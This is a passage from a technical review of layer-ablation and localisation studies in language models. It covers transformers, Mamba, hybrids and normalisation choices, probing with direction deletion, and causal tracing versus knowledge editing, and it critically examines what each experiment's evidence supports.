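Task differences may also be easier to detect when layer 0 doesn't dominate. Abbes and colleagues compared each model's profiles for different tasks using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical shapes. The lowest value for any pair of tasks was 0.95 in Qwen3-8B and 0.80 in Mamba-790M. But a large spike at the same layer in both profiles pushes the similarity towards 1, even if the profiles differ at every other layer. If two profiles each had 94% of the damage at layer 0 and the remaining 6%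 at one other layer, a different one in each profile, their similarity would be 0.996.

Part of the flatness may come from the size of the layers. A Mamba layer has no separate MLP, and Mamba models use about two layers in place of each transformer layer. Mamba-2.8B has 64 layers, while Llama-3.2-3B has 28. Skipping one Mamba layer therefore removes a smaller part of the model. Skipping neighbouring Mamba layers in pairs would be a fairer comparison.

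The shares also don't show whether ablating layer 0 does less damage in Mamba or ablating the other layers does more. Abbes and colleagues score by loss, so they may miss damage to generated answers from ablating later layers, which Song and colleagues found when they compared scoring methods.

The two largest transformers are no flatter by this measure. Layer 0's share is 60% in Qwen3-32B and 61% in Llama-3.1-70B, close to the average for the smaller models. In the Llama models, the share rises steadily with size. The earlier argument that peaks shrink in deeper models was about the middle layers, so these results don't contradict it.

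### Layers a model depends on and layers that fine-tuning changes

Abbes and colleagues call the damage from skipping a layer its Necessity and the amount its weights change during fine-tuning its Plasticity. They mostly fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. In the transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, the layers with the highest Necessity and those with the highest Plasticity are at opposite ends of the model. In Qwen3-8B, skipping layer 0 did the most damage, while fine-tuning mainly changed layers 28 to 35. In the Mamba models, the two rankings overlap more, with moderately positive alignment.

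Layer 0 alone doesn't explain the difference. Without it, the average alignment in the transformers up to 14 billion parameters changed only from −0.39 to −0.35, and the Mamba average stayed at 0.24. This control measures only how well the two rankings agree, so it doesn't show whether the remaining transformer layers have a flat ablation profile.

LoRA doesn't explain the difference either. When Abbes and colleagues trained all the weights of 13 models instead, the alignment kept the same sign in every model.

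At 32 and 70 billion parameters, the alignment is close to zero. Abbes and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning large transformers also changes some early layers. This fits Qwen3-32B, where the largest changes were in layers 4 to 6 and 60 to 63. It fits Llama-3.1-70B less well, because they describe its changes as concentrated in layers 64 to 79 on most tasks.

They also tested a practical consequence by fine-tuning a model on one task and then on another, changing the same few layers both times. In the transformers, perplexity on the first task rose by an average factor of 3.24 when they used the layers with the largest weight changes, and 2.33 when they used those with the smallest. In the SSMs the factors were 2.11 and 2.00, a difference well within the noise. Qwen3-0.6B accounts for much of the transformer gap, with factors of 6.83 and 2.67, but the other four transformers also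 had a larger rise with the layers that changed most. An ablation sweep of a transformer is therefore a poor guide to where fine-tuning will change the weights.

### Why recurrence might spread the damage

Abbes and colleagues argue that layer 0 has a special role in a transformer because the input enters the residual stream only once and every later layer builds on what layer 0 makes of it. They derive a lower bound on the share of the damage in the first half of the model:

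$$\text{early share} \ge \frac{\kappa}{\kappa + L(1+\beta)^L}.$$

Roughly, $\kappa$ is how many times larger layer 0's update is than any later one, and $\beta$ limits how strongly a layer responds to a small change in its input. The bound is very weak for deep models. With 32 layers, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 10$, it guarantees an early share of only 1.5%, which is compatible with almost any profile.

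For Mamba, they argue that no layer has a privileged role because every layer reads the current token through its own gate, and that one layer's influence on another fades with the distance between them because the recurrence shrinks old information. But the recurrence uses $A_t$ to carry the state from one token to the next within a layer, not to carry changes from one layer to the next. Mamba layers also read the token from a residual stream, as transformer layers do. The measured difference between the two groups is therefore better supported than this explanation of it.

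The theory predicts that if a transformer received the token embeddings again at every layer, layer 0 would lose its special role, and the mechanism that concentrates damage in the early layers should disappear. Abbes and colleagues did not run this experiment.

They also tested RWKV6-3B, another recurrent model without attention, and Falcon-Mamba-7B. Alignment was 0.54 in RWKV6-3B, higher than in any Mamba model, and −0.02 in Falcon-Mamba-7B. They report no layer-0 share for either model, so these results add to the comparison with fine-tuning but not to the evidence about flatness.

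### Hybrid models

A hybrid model contains both attention and a recurrent mechanism, so the two can be compared without changing the training data. Zamba2-2.7B has 45 Mamba layers and nine layers that also contain attention. Those nine make up 16.7% of the layers but account for only 10.4% of the damage from single-layer skipping. Yet they account for 36.3% of the LoRA changes during fine-tuning. The whole model's alignment of 0.05 thus averages over two kinds of layer that behave differently.

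Position may account for some of the difference in damage. The attention layers start at position 6, so the first layers, which usually cause the most damage when ablated, are all Mamba layers. If those first layers accounted for about two fifths of the total damage, ablating each of the remaining Mamba layers would do no more damage than ablating an attention layer.

*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* ablates two small hybrid models layer by layer. Qwen3.5-0.8B is a sequential hybrid with 24 layers, of which 18 use linear attention, a recurrent mechanism that needs less computation on long texts, and six use ordinary attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B is a parallel hybrid with 36 layers, each containing an SSM path and an attention path.

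In the Qwen hybrid, the largest drops came from a few layers. Skipping layer 15, which has ordinary attention, caused the largest average drop on two multiple-choice benchmarks, followed by layer 0. Attention layers 3 and 7 also mattered more than most. In the Falcon hybrid, removing the first SSM path caused the largest drop, and early SSM paths mattered more than late ones, but the damage was otherwise spread more widely, especially for attention.

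This is weaker evidence that the parallel design flattens the profile than it first appears. Skipping a Qwen layer also removes its MLP, while zeroing one Falcon path leaves the other path and the MLP running. Falcon would probably have a flatter profile even if the two designs distributed their computations the same way. A sweep that skipped whole Falcon layers would help separate the effect of the design from that of the ablation method.

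The same study also removed all the SSM paths or all the attention paths from one third of Falcon's layers at a time. These are the accuracies on MMLU and on grade-school maths problems:

| Paths removed from Falcon-H1-0.5B | MMLU | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.568 | 0.400 |
| SSM, early third | 0.255 | 0.020 |
| SSM, middle third | 0.454 | 0.280 |
| SSM, late third | 0.538 | 0.160 |
| Attention, early third | 0.278 | 0.040 |
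| Attention, middle third | 0.441 | 0.000 |
| Attention, late third | 0.553 | 0.260 |

Removing attention from the middle third of the layers reduced the maths score to zero, while removing the SSM paths from the same layers left it at 0.280. The two ablations lowered the MMLU score by about the same amount. Falcon's middle attention therefore seems particularly important for maths, although its single-layer attention profile is fairly flat. The maths scores in these conditions come from only 50 problems, so small differences between the other rows mean little.

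The study also suggests that hybrids tolerate missing layers better than transformers. Removing six random layers multiplied the perplexity of the Qwen hybrid by about 5,400 on average, compared with about 641,000 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary transformer with the same number of layers. But only one of the hybrid's five trials removed layer 0. Perplexity reached 204,370 in that trial and averaged about 350 in the other four. A random choice of six layers out of 24 includes layer 0 a quarter of the time, so the comparison may largely depend on how often each model lost layer 0.

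Removing the six attention layers raised the hybrid's perplexity to 625, which was more damaging than the four random trials that left layer 0 in place. The study describes it as much less damaging than removing six random layers, but the same outlier skews that comparison.

### Ordinary transformers also differ

Two transformers can solve the same task, one with a much more localised mechanism than the other. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and then swapped the numbers to reverse the answer. All six models were right at least 98% of the time. Bhardia and colleagues used activation patching to measure how much of the original answer each attention head could restore.

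In Qwen2.5-3B, two heads in layer 24 restored 37% and 20% of the logit difference, while the next strongest head restored 7%. Bhardia and colleagues plotted the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most. "Yes" and "no" prompts overlapped before layer 24 and separated after it. The three other Qwen models had a similar structure. In Llama 3 8B, the prompts were already separated at the input to layer 13, although the strongest head was in layer 15. In Gemma 2 9B, they began to separate around layer 18, well before the strongest head in layer 25.

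Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many heads. Their own measurements support this for Gemma better than for Llama:

| Model | Strongest head's layer | Relative depth | Restored by strongest head | Restored by next head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 | 0.69 | 37% | 20% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 | 0.63 | 32% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 | 0.63 | 33% | 17% |
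| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 | 0.67 | 22% | 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 0.48 | 23% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25 | 0.61 | 8% | 7% |

The strongest head stands out from the next one at least as clearly in Llama as in any of the Qwen models. The evidence that the signal appears earlier in Llama is better but also limited, because the plot shows only two directions of a vector with thousands of entries. The answer could be present in the Qwen stream before it becomes visible in the plot.

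The Qwen heads are all at a relative depth of 0.6 to 0.7, where attention patching also peaked for choices between sooner and later rewards. Layer 15 is also one of the two layers whose removal most harmed maths in Llama-3.1-8B. This agreement with other results makes it more likely that the families organise their computations differently, though patching heads isn't the same as skipping layers.

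Abbes and colleagues found another difference between the families by ablating attention and MLP sublayers separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention and MLP damage profiles had a rank correlation of 0.43, and the six layers where ablation did the most damage overlapped by 67%. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation was −0.03 and the overlap was 27%, compared with 17% expected by chance. A sweep that skips whole Qwen layers therefore combines two rather different profiles.

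Models can also differ in which tokens carry information from layer to layer. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested full stops and question marks in short logic puzzles. They set the whole residual stream to zero at those tokens, one layer at a time, and judged the punctuation necessary if accuracy collapsed. They then zeroed every other token instead, and judged the punctuation sufficient if accuracy stayed high.

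In GPT-2 small, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient at five of the 12 layers, compared with one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek coding model and none in Gemma. At three of Gemma's layers, punctuation was sufficient but not necessary, so other tokens must have held copies of the information.

The experiment locates information at certain tokens and doesn't measure what a layer contributes. A late question mark may matter simply because it is close to where the model gives its answer. Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights but used LoRA for the other two models, and this difference in training could affect where the information goes. They suggest that context length or normalisation might explain the differences between the models, but they list GPT-2 as post-norm when it is pre-norm.

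### Normalisation can move the damage to the other end

The clearest controlled evidence that a design choice changes the profile comes from *Mix-LN* (2024), which compares pre-norm and post-norm versions of a 130-million-parameter LLaMA model. In the pre-norm version, removing most layers after the first did negligible damage. In the post-norm version, removing early layers such as 0 to 7 did little damage, while layers 9 to 11 were critical. Post-norm training therefore moved the sensitive layers from the start of the model to the end, but didn't flatten the profile.

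The equations suggest why. If $\mathrm{N}$ is the normalisation and each layer is treated as a single sublayer, the two designs are

$$\text{pre-norm: } x_{l+1} = x_l + u_l(\mathrm{N}(x_l)), \qquad \text{post-norm: } x_{l+1} = \mathrm{N}\big(x_l + u_l(x_l)\big).$$

The residual stream in a pre-norm transformer grows as layers add to it. If 80 layers add independent vectors of the same length, the last vector is only about $1/\sqrt{80} = 11\%$ as long as the stream it joins. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) uses this growth to explain why people can prune many of the deeper layers of Llama 2 70B with little loss.

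A post-norm model instead rescales the whole stream after each addition. If each update is as long as the stream and independent of it, every layer shrinks the older contributions by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. After 12 layers, less than 2% of the stream's length comes directly from layer 0. *Mix-LN* gives a related explanation, that the early layers of a post-norm model learn little because they receive very small gradients during training.

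*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposed LayerNorm Scaling as a remedy for the weak late layers of pre-norm models. It multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$, counting from 1, which slows the growth of the residual stream. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested whether this makes late layers matter more, and so evens out the profile, by skipping single layers in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters and measuring the effect on later layers. Scaling did not discernibly increase the use of late layers, and it seemed to concentrate computation earlier.

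Another training method worked better in the same study, which was to start with a shallow model and insert more layers during training. Models grown this way used their depth more than models that had all their layers from the start, both with and without LayerNorm Scaling. The evidence comes from skipping layers and measuring the effect on later ones, but a larger effect on later layers does not necessarily mean a flatter profile at the output.

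For the newest designs, a flatter profile is only an expectation. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, replaced the usual skip connection in a post-norm transformer. They trained models with more than 1,000 layers and got better perplexity than with pre-norm. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports a method that kept its lead over the alternatives up to 512 layers, whereas ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving after 256. If extra layers keep lowering the loss, they must do something useful. But these results compare complete models of different depths and don't measure how much removing a layer would hurt performance.

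### Training with missing layers

A more direct way to flatten a profile is to skip layers at random during training. LayerDrop (2019) does this to make transformers easier to prune. LayerSkip (2024) skips later layers more often than earlier ones and trains the model to make predictions from intermediate layers.

If training skips each of 32 layers independently with a probability of 0.1, the complete model runs only $0.9^{32} \approx 3\%$ of the time. If skipping one particular layer raises the loss by 4 nats, those skips add about $0.1 \times 4 = 0.4$ nats to the average training loss. Training can reduce this increase by developing other layers that can do the same work, which makes the model less dependent on any single layer.

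*Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) tests models trained with layer dropout, the largest with 906 million parameters. Their loss rose gradually as layers were removed, while the loss of ordinary models rose sharply as soon as any were missing. The average dropout rate during training predicted how well a model tolerated skipped layers. The experiments varied the number of layers removed, so they provide good evidence of greater tolerance but not a layer-by-layer profile. If training skipped late layers more often, the late part of the profile would probably flatten most while the early spike survived.

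A flat profile in such a model would be weak evidence that the task has no particular location, because the training rewards redundancy that single-layer ablation can't detect.

The training objective may also affect the profile. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the tokens over several steps instead of generating them from left to right. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) used an algorithm to choose which LLaDA-8B layers to skip. The algorithm chose mostly layers in the first 40 to 60% of the model, whereas pruning studies of ordinary language models often remove deeper ones.

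LLaDA kept 94% of its maths score with eight layers removed, but only 40% when the algorithm was free to choose neighbouring layers. This suggests that the early layers can replace each other, but not when too many neighbours are missing at once. The experiment isn't a full sweep, because the algorithm chose the layers in advance.

### Parallel sublayers, experts and loops

In some transformers, attention and the MLP in the same layer read the same input, so that

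$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_l(x_l) + m_l(x_l).$$

When attention and the MLP run in parallel, the MLP can't use what attention has just added, so a 32-layer model has 32 successive steps instead of 64. This shorter chain might make a missing layer less damaging, but Lad and colleagues found that removing the first layer was still catastrophic in Pythia models, which use this design. Parallel sublayers therefore don't remove the early spike, though they may change the middle of the profile.

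In a mixture-of-experts model such as Mixtral, a router chooses which of a layer's alternative MLPs, called experts, to use for each token:

$$m_l(x) = \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

Here $E_i$ is expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its router weight. Mixtral also has cornerstone sublayers, so using experts doesn't guarantee a flat profile.

Routing is more likely to affect how a task is distributed within a layer. If the router chooses two of eight experts for each token and uses them all equally often, removing one expert affects a quarter of the tokens. But if tokens from one task nearly always go to the same expert, removing that expert could destroy the task and leave most other text untouched. Skipping the whole layer would mix this expert's effect with those of the other seven, so a search for a hub in such a model should remove experts as well as layers. These effects are predicted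 from the design, not measured.

Looped models run the same block of layers several times, so "skip layer 2" is ambiguous. If a block of four layers runs eight times, the model has 32 steps but only four sets of layer weights. An experimenter could skip layer 2 in one pass, which removes one of the 32 steps, or in all eight passes, which removes a quarter of them.

The two sweeps could give very different profiles. If each pass improves the answer slightly, skipping a layer in one pass might do almost no damage at any of the 32 steps, giving a flat profile, while skipping the same layer in every pass might ruin the output. These are again only expectations. Because each layer runs at eight different depths, a full description needs a grid of four layers by eight passes. Some looped models also feed the original embeddings back in at each pass, so they would be a natural test of the prediction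 by Abbes and colleagues about layer 0.

### Separating architecture from data and size

Most of these comparisons change several things at once. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models differ in training text, tokenizer, size and training methods as well as in architecture. Two transformers can also differ more from each other than the averages for two architectures do. Layer 0's share of the damage is 94% in Qwen3-1.7B and 32% in Llama-3.2-1B, a gap of 62 percentage points, while the gap between the transformer and Mamba averages is 43 points.

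Model size doesn't consistently explain these differences either. As the models get larger, layer 0's share falls from about 90% to 60% in Qwen3 but rises from 32% to 61% in Llama. The Llama trend is also harder to interpret because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning a larger one and training them to imitate larger models.

The stronger evidence comes from experiments that compare otherwise similar models differing in one feature, such as normalisation in *Mix-LN* or layer dropout in *Don't Drop Dropout*. These show that design and training can each change how a model responds to missing layers. But the models have fewer than a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

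A better-matched comparison for Mamba is possible with existing models. The original Mamba models and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and released in a similar range of sizes. An experimenter could compute layer 0's share for each pair, using the same prompts and score, and skip two Mamba layers for every Pythia layer. If the Mamba profiles were still clearly flatter, neither the training text nor the size of the layers could easily explain it. Measuring how much of the remaining difference is due to chance would also require several models of each kind, trained from different random starting weights.

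## What a peak does and does not prove

Suppose that skipping layer 15 ruins a model's arithmetic but barely affects a well-matched control task, and that removing this layer still damages arithmetic the most with new prompts and another kind of ablation. The model then clearly relies on layer 15 for arithmetic, but the layer may not do the arithmetic itself, because a layer can be indispensable without computing any part of the answer.

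The layer at a peak may only relay information. In the prompt "7 + 5 =", one layer might compute the sum at the token "5", and a later attention sublayer might copy it to the "=", where the model has to answer. Skipping either layer would destroy the answer. To tell them apart, an experimenter can compare each layer's output on different problems. A layer that writes the sum should produce similar outputs for 7 + 5 and 3 + 9, but a different one for 7 + 6. The best candidate for the addition is the earliest layer, at any token, whose output depends on the sum in this way. A probe trained to find the sum is less reliable, because even a linear probe can add 7 and 5 itself if the residual stream holds them separately.

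The layer may instead put information into a format that later layers can use, as the first layer of a transformer seems to do for every token. To test this, one could replace the layer with a linear map that is applied to each token separately and trained to reproduce the layer's output on text without arithmetic. If the model could then add again, the layer was probably changing the format rather than doing the addition.

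A peak may also occur because the layer supplies something that many tasks need. A control task rules this out only for the abilities it requires. For example, asking the model to repeat one of the numbers in an addition problem can show whether the layer adds numbers or only represents them. Trivia questions can't show this because they don't require the model to represent those numbers.

### Deleting one direction does not remove the information

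Researchers often combine a probe with a narrower kind of ablation. They train the probe to read some variable from the residual stream $h$ after a layer, take the direction $w$ that the probe uses (a vector of length 1), and delete it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

When researchers try to delete a variable at one layer, they conclude that the model needs it there if accuracy falls sharply, and that it doesn't if accuracy hardly changes. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion leaves the variable in place.

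The evidence comes mainly from four-layer models, including transformers, Mamba models and older recurrent networks. Jiang trained them on three tasks: tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even (parity), combining permutations of three items, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After each deletion, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

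A stream with two entries shows how this can happen. Suppose both entries hold the same variable, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second entry. Accuracy collapses if the rest of the model uses the first entry, even though $y is still present, but doesn't change if the model uses the second, even though it needs $y$. Jiang found both patterns. Deleting the probe's direction removed nearly a third of the task accuracy on brackets, but at most 4.9% on parity and permutations.

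A stricter test is to delete a direction, train a new probe, delete its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than chance. Jiang used this existing method, called iterative nullspace projection, and deleted the same number of random directions as a control. On parity and permutations, the models lost 78 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random directions removed at most 3.9%. The near-zero effect of deleting one direction was therefore misleading.

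Even this method isn't conclusive. In many cases Jiang reached the limit on the number of deleted directions before the probes fell to chance. In one Mamba model the probes fell to chance after 23 deletions, but the model still solved the parity task. It may have held the variable in a form that no linear probe can read.

The refitting check needs no extra ablation in a layer sweep. Skipping layer $l$ leaves $x_{l+1} = x_l$, so a new probe fitted after the skipped layer is the same as one fitted on the layer's input. If that probe can decode the variable, skipping the layer didn't remove the variable from the residual stream, and the damage has some other cause.

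### The best layer to read and the worst layer to damage

Jiang also fine-tuned three pretrained models on the bracket task and repeated the single-direction deletion at every layer. The drops are in percentage points, with standard deviations over four fine-tuning runs.

| Model | Layers | Best probe layer | Layer where deletion did most damage | Drop in accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 11 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
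| Pythia-410M | 24 | 22 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 24 | 23 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

The ablation peak comes before the probe peak in all three models. The exact location of the ablation peak in Pythia-410M is doubtful, because the drop at layer 9 varied between runs by more than its average size. On parity, deletion produced no clear peak in either of the two smaller models.

The late layers still need the nesting depth, because it is the answer and has to reach the output. It seems likely that the late stream holds the depth in many directions, so losing one makes no difference, while the middle layers depend on a particular direction that later layers read. A patching experiment on Mamba-130M fits this account. Copying the stream after layer 22 from one run into another restored 98.4% of the original logit gap on brackets, although deleting a single direction that late did almost no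 harm. The patch also copied everything the earlier layers had written, so it doesn't show that layer 22 computed the depth.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found a similar gap with another method. The prompts asked which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". In Llama-3-8B, the arrangement of numbers in the residual stream followed a logarithmic scale most closely at layer 23. But at layer 5, shifting the stream along a direction for magnitude changed the model's choice 4.07 times as much as shifting it along a random direction, while at layer 23 the ratio was only 1.22. The contrast was weaker in Mistral, where the ratio was 2.85 at an early layer and 2.29 at a late one.

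The effects were small, about 2.8 percentage points at Llama's layer 5. Cacioli also points out that late layers might use magnitude in a way that one linear direction misses. Still, the order agrees with the steering experiments on Qwen3, which worked best several layers before the best probe layer, so a probe peak is a poor substitute for an ablation peak.

### A hub for spatial reasoning

Unlike most studies of hubs, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried to put back what they had removed. Their main example is layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, a 32-layer model trained on text and images. They defined a direction $v$ as the difference between the average embedding of the model's text tokens and that of its image tokens. They deleted $v$ from the stream after one layer at a time while the model answered questions in plain text. The questions came from a spatial task, which describes a series of moves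 and asks whether they lead back to the start, and a control task, which asks whether a logical expression is true.

Deleting $v$ after layer 5 lowered spatial accuracy by 27.6 points and raised control accuracy by 5.6. The spatial loss was at most 6.0 points at layers 0 to 4, but 20.8 at layer 6 and 21.2 at layer 7. These results fit a band of layers at least as well as a single hub.

In a separate run, Zhang, Wang and colleagues added a fixed amount of $v$ back one or two layers later:

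| Change to Chameleon-7B | Spatial accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.2% |
| Delete $v$ after layer 5 | 34.0% |
| Delete after layer 5, add back after layer 6 | 42.0% |
| Delete after layer 5, add back after layer 7 | 41.2% |
| Delete after layer 20 | 48.0% |
| Delete after layer 20, add back after layer 21 | 45.6% |

The deletion at layer 5 cost 13.2 points, and adding $v$ back at layer 6 recovered 8.0 of them. This looks like evidence of sufficiency. But when they added random directions of the same length instead, the recovery was 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8. Zhang, Wang and colleagues accept that the recovery isn't specific to $v$. The experiment therefore shows that the damage is partly reversible, not that $v$ carried the missing information. (Adding twice as much of $v$ reduced accuracy to zero.)

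The deletions are better evidence that $v$ matters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues deleted $v$ after every layer from 0 to 7 and compared the result with changes of the same size in random directions. The spatial task lost 15.2 points more than the control when they deleted $v$, but 1.9 points less than the control when they made the random changes.

The drops of 27.6 and 13.2 points come from runs with different protocols. The intact model scored 42.0% in the first and 47.2% in the second, a gap of 5.2 points, but after the deletion it scored 14.4% and 34.0%, a gap of 19.6 points. The height of the peak therefore depends heavily on the evaluation protocol. The task's questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and the model was below that even before the deletion. Many of its errors may be responses that the scoring program couldn't interpret. The control also has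 two possible answers, and its accuracy didn't fall, so a general failure to answer can't fully explain the drops.

Deleting a direction after layer 5 is also different from skipping layer 5:

$$\text{skipping: } \tilde x_6 = x_5, \qquad \text{deleting } v\text{: } \tilde x_6 = (x_5 + u_5) - \big[v \cdot (x_5 + u_5)\big]\,v.$$

Suppose the embeddings and earlier layers have written 10 units along $v$ and layer 5 adds 1 more. Skipping layer 5 leaves 10 units, while the deletion leaves none. In other directions, skipping removes everything layer 5 writes, while the deletion removes nothing. The spatial result therefore identifies a depth at which the model depends on $v$, regardless of which layers wrote it. A sweep that skipped whole layers might peak somewhere else.

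Emu3, another model in the study, seemed to have two hubs, in layers 0 to 7 and 24 to 31. Deletions in the two regions harmed the same tasks by similar amounts, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the regions hold redundant copies of the spatial information. But deleting either copy alone did clear damage, when it should have done little if the other copy were enough. The later hub also disappeared when the researchers recomputed the direction from real images instead of random image tokens.

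### Causal tracing and where edits work

If a located layer really stores or computes something, one might expect it to be the right place to intervene. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) relied on this idea in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, which introduced causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the method and test the idea. Tracing a fact takes three runs:

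1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. In their example, "Seattle" has a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations at one token in a few neighbouring MLP layers, and measure the probability once more.

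The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{intact}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If the restored activations raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be $0.499/0.922 \approx 0.54$.

Averaged over many facts, the effects were largest in fairly early MLP layers. Meng and colleagues therefore designed their editing method, ROME, to change one weight matrix in one of those layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

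Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and found that ROME did not work better on a fact at the layers where that fact had a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

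Those percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% may reflect the failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues report the same conclusion with other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets. They also tried versions of the editing problem that resemble causal tracing more closely. In one, called Fact Forcing, the edit has to make the model give the true answer despite a noisy subject. Tracing helped predict success there, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

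This is compatible with Meng and colleagues' original observation. Early layers could be good places to edit on average, and have the largest average tracing effects, even if tracing a particular fact doesn't improve the choice of layer for that fact. An edit can also work without changing the place where the model stores the old answer, as long as it adds a stronger signal for the new one. Editing success is therefore not a good test of where the original computation takes place, and a failed edit wouldn't show that there is no hub.

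Later studies mostly support Hase and colleagues, with exceptions. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that found the same weak relation between tracing effects and editing success in more models, and uses gradients instead of tracing to choose layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares average tracing effects with editing success across layers. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in a second model, Dream, where editing worked well over a much wider range of layers. In both models, causal tracing agreed closely with ablating the MLPs and with a gradient method, so the mismatch in Dream isn't specific to tracing.

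*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Gemma 3, the traced layers did better than the last three layers on four of five measures of editing. This is a modest success for tracing, because the lead was less than half a point on three of those four measures and the last three layers are a weak baseline.

The traced layer can also depend on the wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location traced to layers 16, 12 and 20. These are only a few examples, but shifts this large would matter to anyone editing a single layer. Further training can move the peak too. In *Moir* (2026), which still uses tracing to choose layers, the peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. By contrast, the maths layers that Nepal and colleagues found mostly stayed in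 place through such training.

Factual recall may be better described by a band of layers than by a single layer. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports better results on LLaMA3-8B from editing a selected layer and its neighbours than from editing the selected layer alone. Editing a layer fixed in advance did worst of the three, which the paper interprets as a sign that knowledge is spread over layers. That may be right, but editing several layers also gives the method more weights to change.

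### Ablation against retraining

A large loss after an ablation shows that the trained model relies on the ablated component, but not that a model needs such a component to do the task. Testing that requires training a model without it from the start. *Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) compared the two measurements and found that they can differ by about a factor of ten.

The models were convolutional networks, not language models, and they labeled each position in a genome. A convolution combines only nearby positions, so the networks contain extra blocks that let each position use information from farther away. On simulated genomes, removing these blocks from a trained network lowered accuracy by 0.351, while training without them lowered it by 0.042, a ratio of 8.3. On real genomes, the ratio was 16.1.

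The cause was normalisation, which rescaled activations in these networks using averages over the whole sequence and so gave every position a rough summary of all the others. Each block contained its own normalisation, so removing the blocks also removed some of the steps that supplied this summary. A network trained without the blocks learned to get the summary from the remaining normalisation.

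Tian checked this by changing only the normalisation. At one level of difficulty, the two versions compare as follows:

| Normalisation | Loss when removing the blocks | Loss when training without them |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each position | 0.437 | 0.374 |
| Averaged along the sequence | 0.410 | 0.045 |

Ablation caused nearly the same losses in both kinds of network, so it couldn't show on its own that only one kind had an easy substitute for the blocks. Ablation also gave the wrong trend as the simulated task became harder. The share of above-chance accuracy that survived removing the longest-range blocks fell from 0.79 to 0.28, but with retraining it fell only from 0.97 to 0.90.

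Transformers normalise each token separately, so this mechanism shouldn't affect them. Tian's ratios were only 1.1 to 1.3 when no average was taken across the sequence. The general difference between ablating a layer and retraining without it still applies to language models, most clearly at the first layer. A sweep can support a claim about how one trained model does a task, but not a claim that transformers need a layer at that depth to do it.

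### Four verdicts

An experimenter can reach one of four verdicts from a peak or a flat profile. No published standard sets the cut-offs, so the experimenter should choose them before looking at the results. For example, requiring a single hub to account for more than half of the damage left after subtracting the control would be reasonable.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Single hub | One layer causes most of the task-specific damage, on new prompts and with at least two kinds of replacement. Patching in that layer's output alone restores much of the answer, and patching its neighbours' outputs does not. |
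| Band | No single layer passes these tests, but a short run of neighbouring layers does when the experimenter ablates or patches them together. Equally long runs elsewhere do much less task-specific damage. |
| Distributed | Removing larger groups of layers harms the task more than the control, but the harm is similar wherever the group lies. The error bars are small enough to exclude a peak of a size stated in advance, and searches for backups find none that explain the flat profile. |
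| Undetermined | The tests disagree, the control is inadequate, or the measurements are too noisy to support any of the other verdicts. |

The patch should copy only what the layer adds, $u_h$, not the whole stream $x_{h+1}$. Patching the whole stream also copies what every earlier layer added, and late enough in the model, this will restore almost any answer. A useful check is to take the patch from a third prompt. If patching in $u_h$ from a prompt about Germany makes the model answer "Berlin" to a question about France, the layer supplies information that selects the answer and doesn't just repair a disturbed stream.

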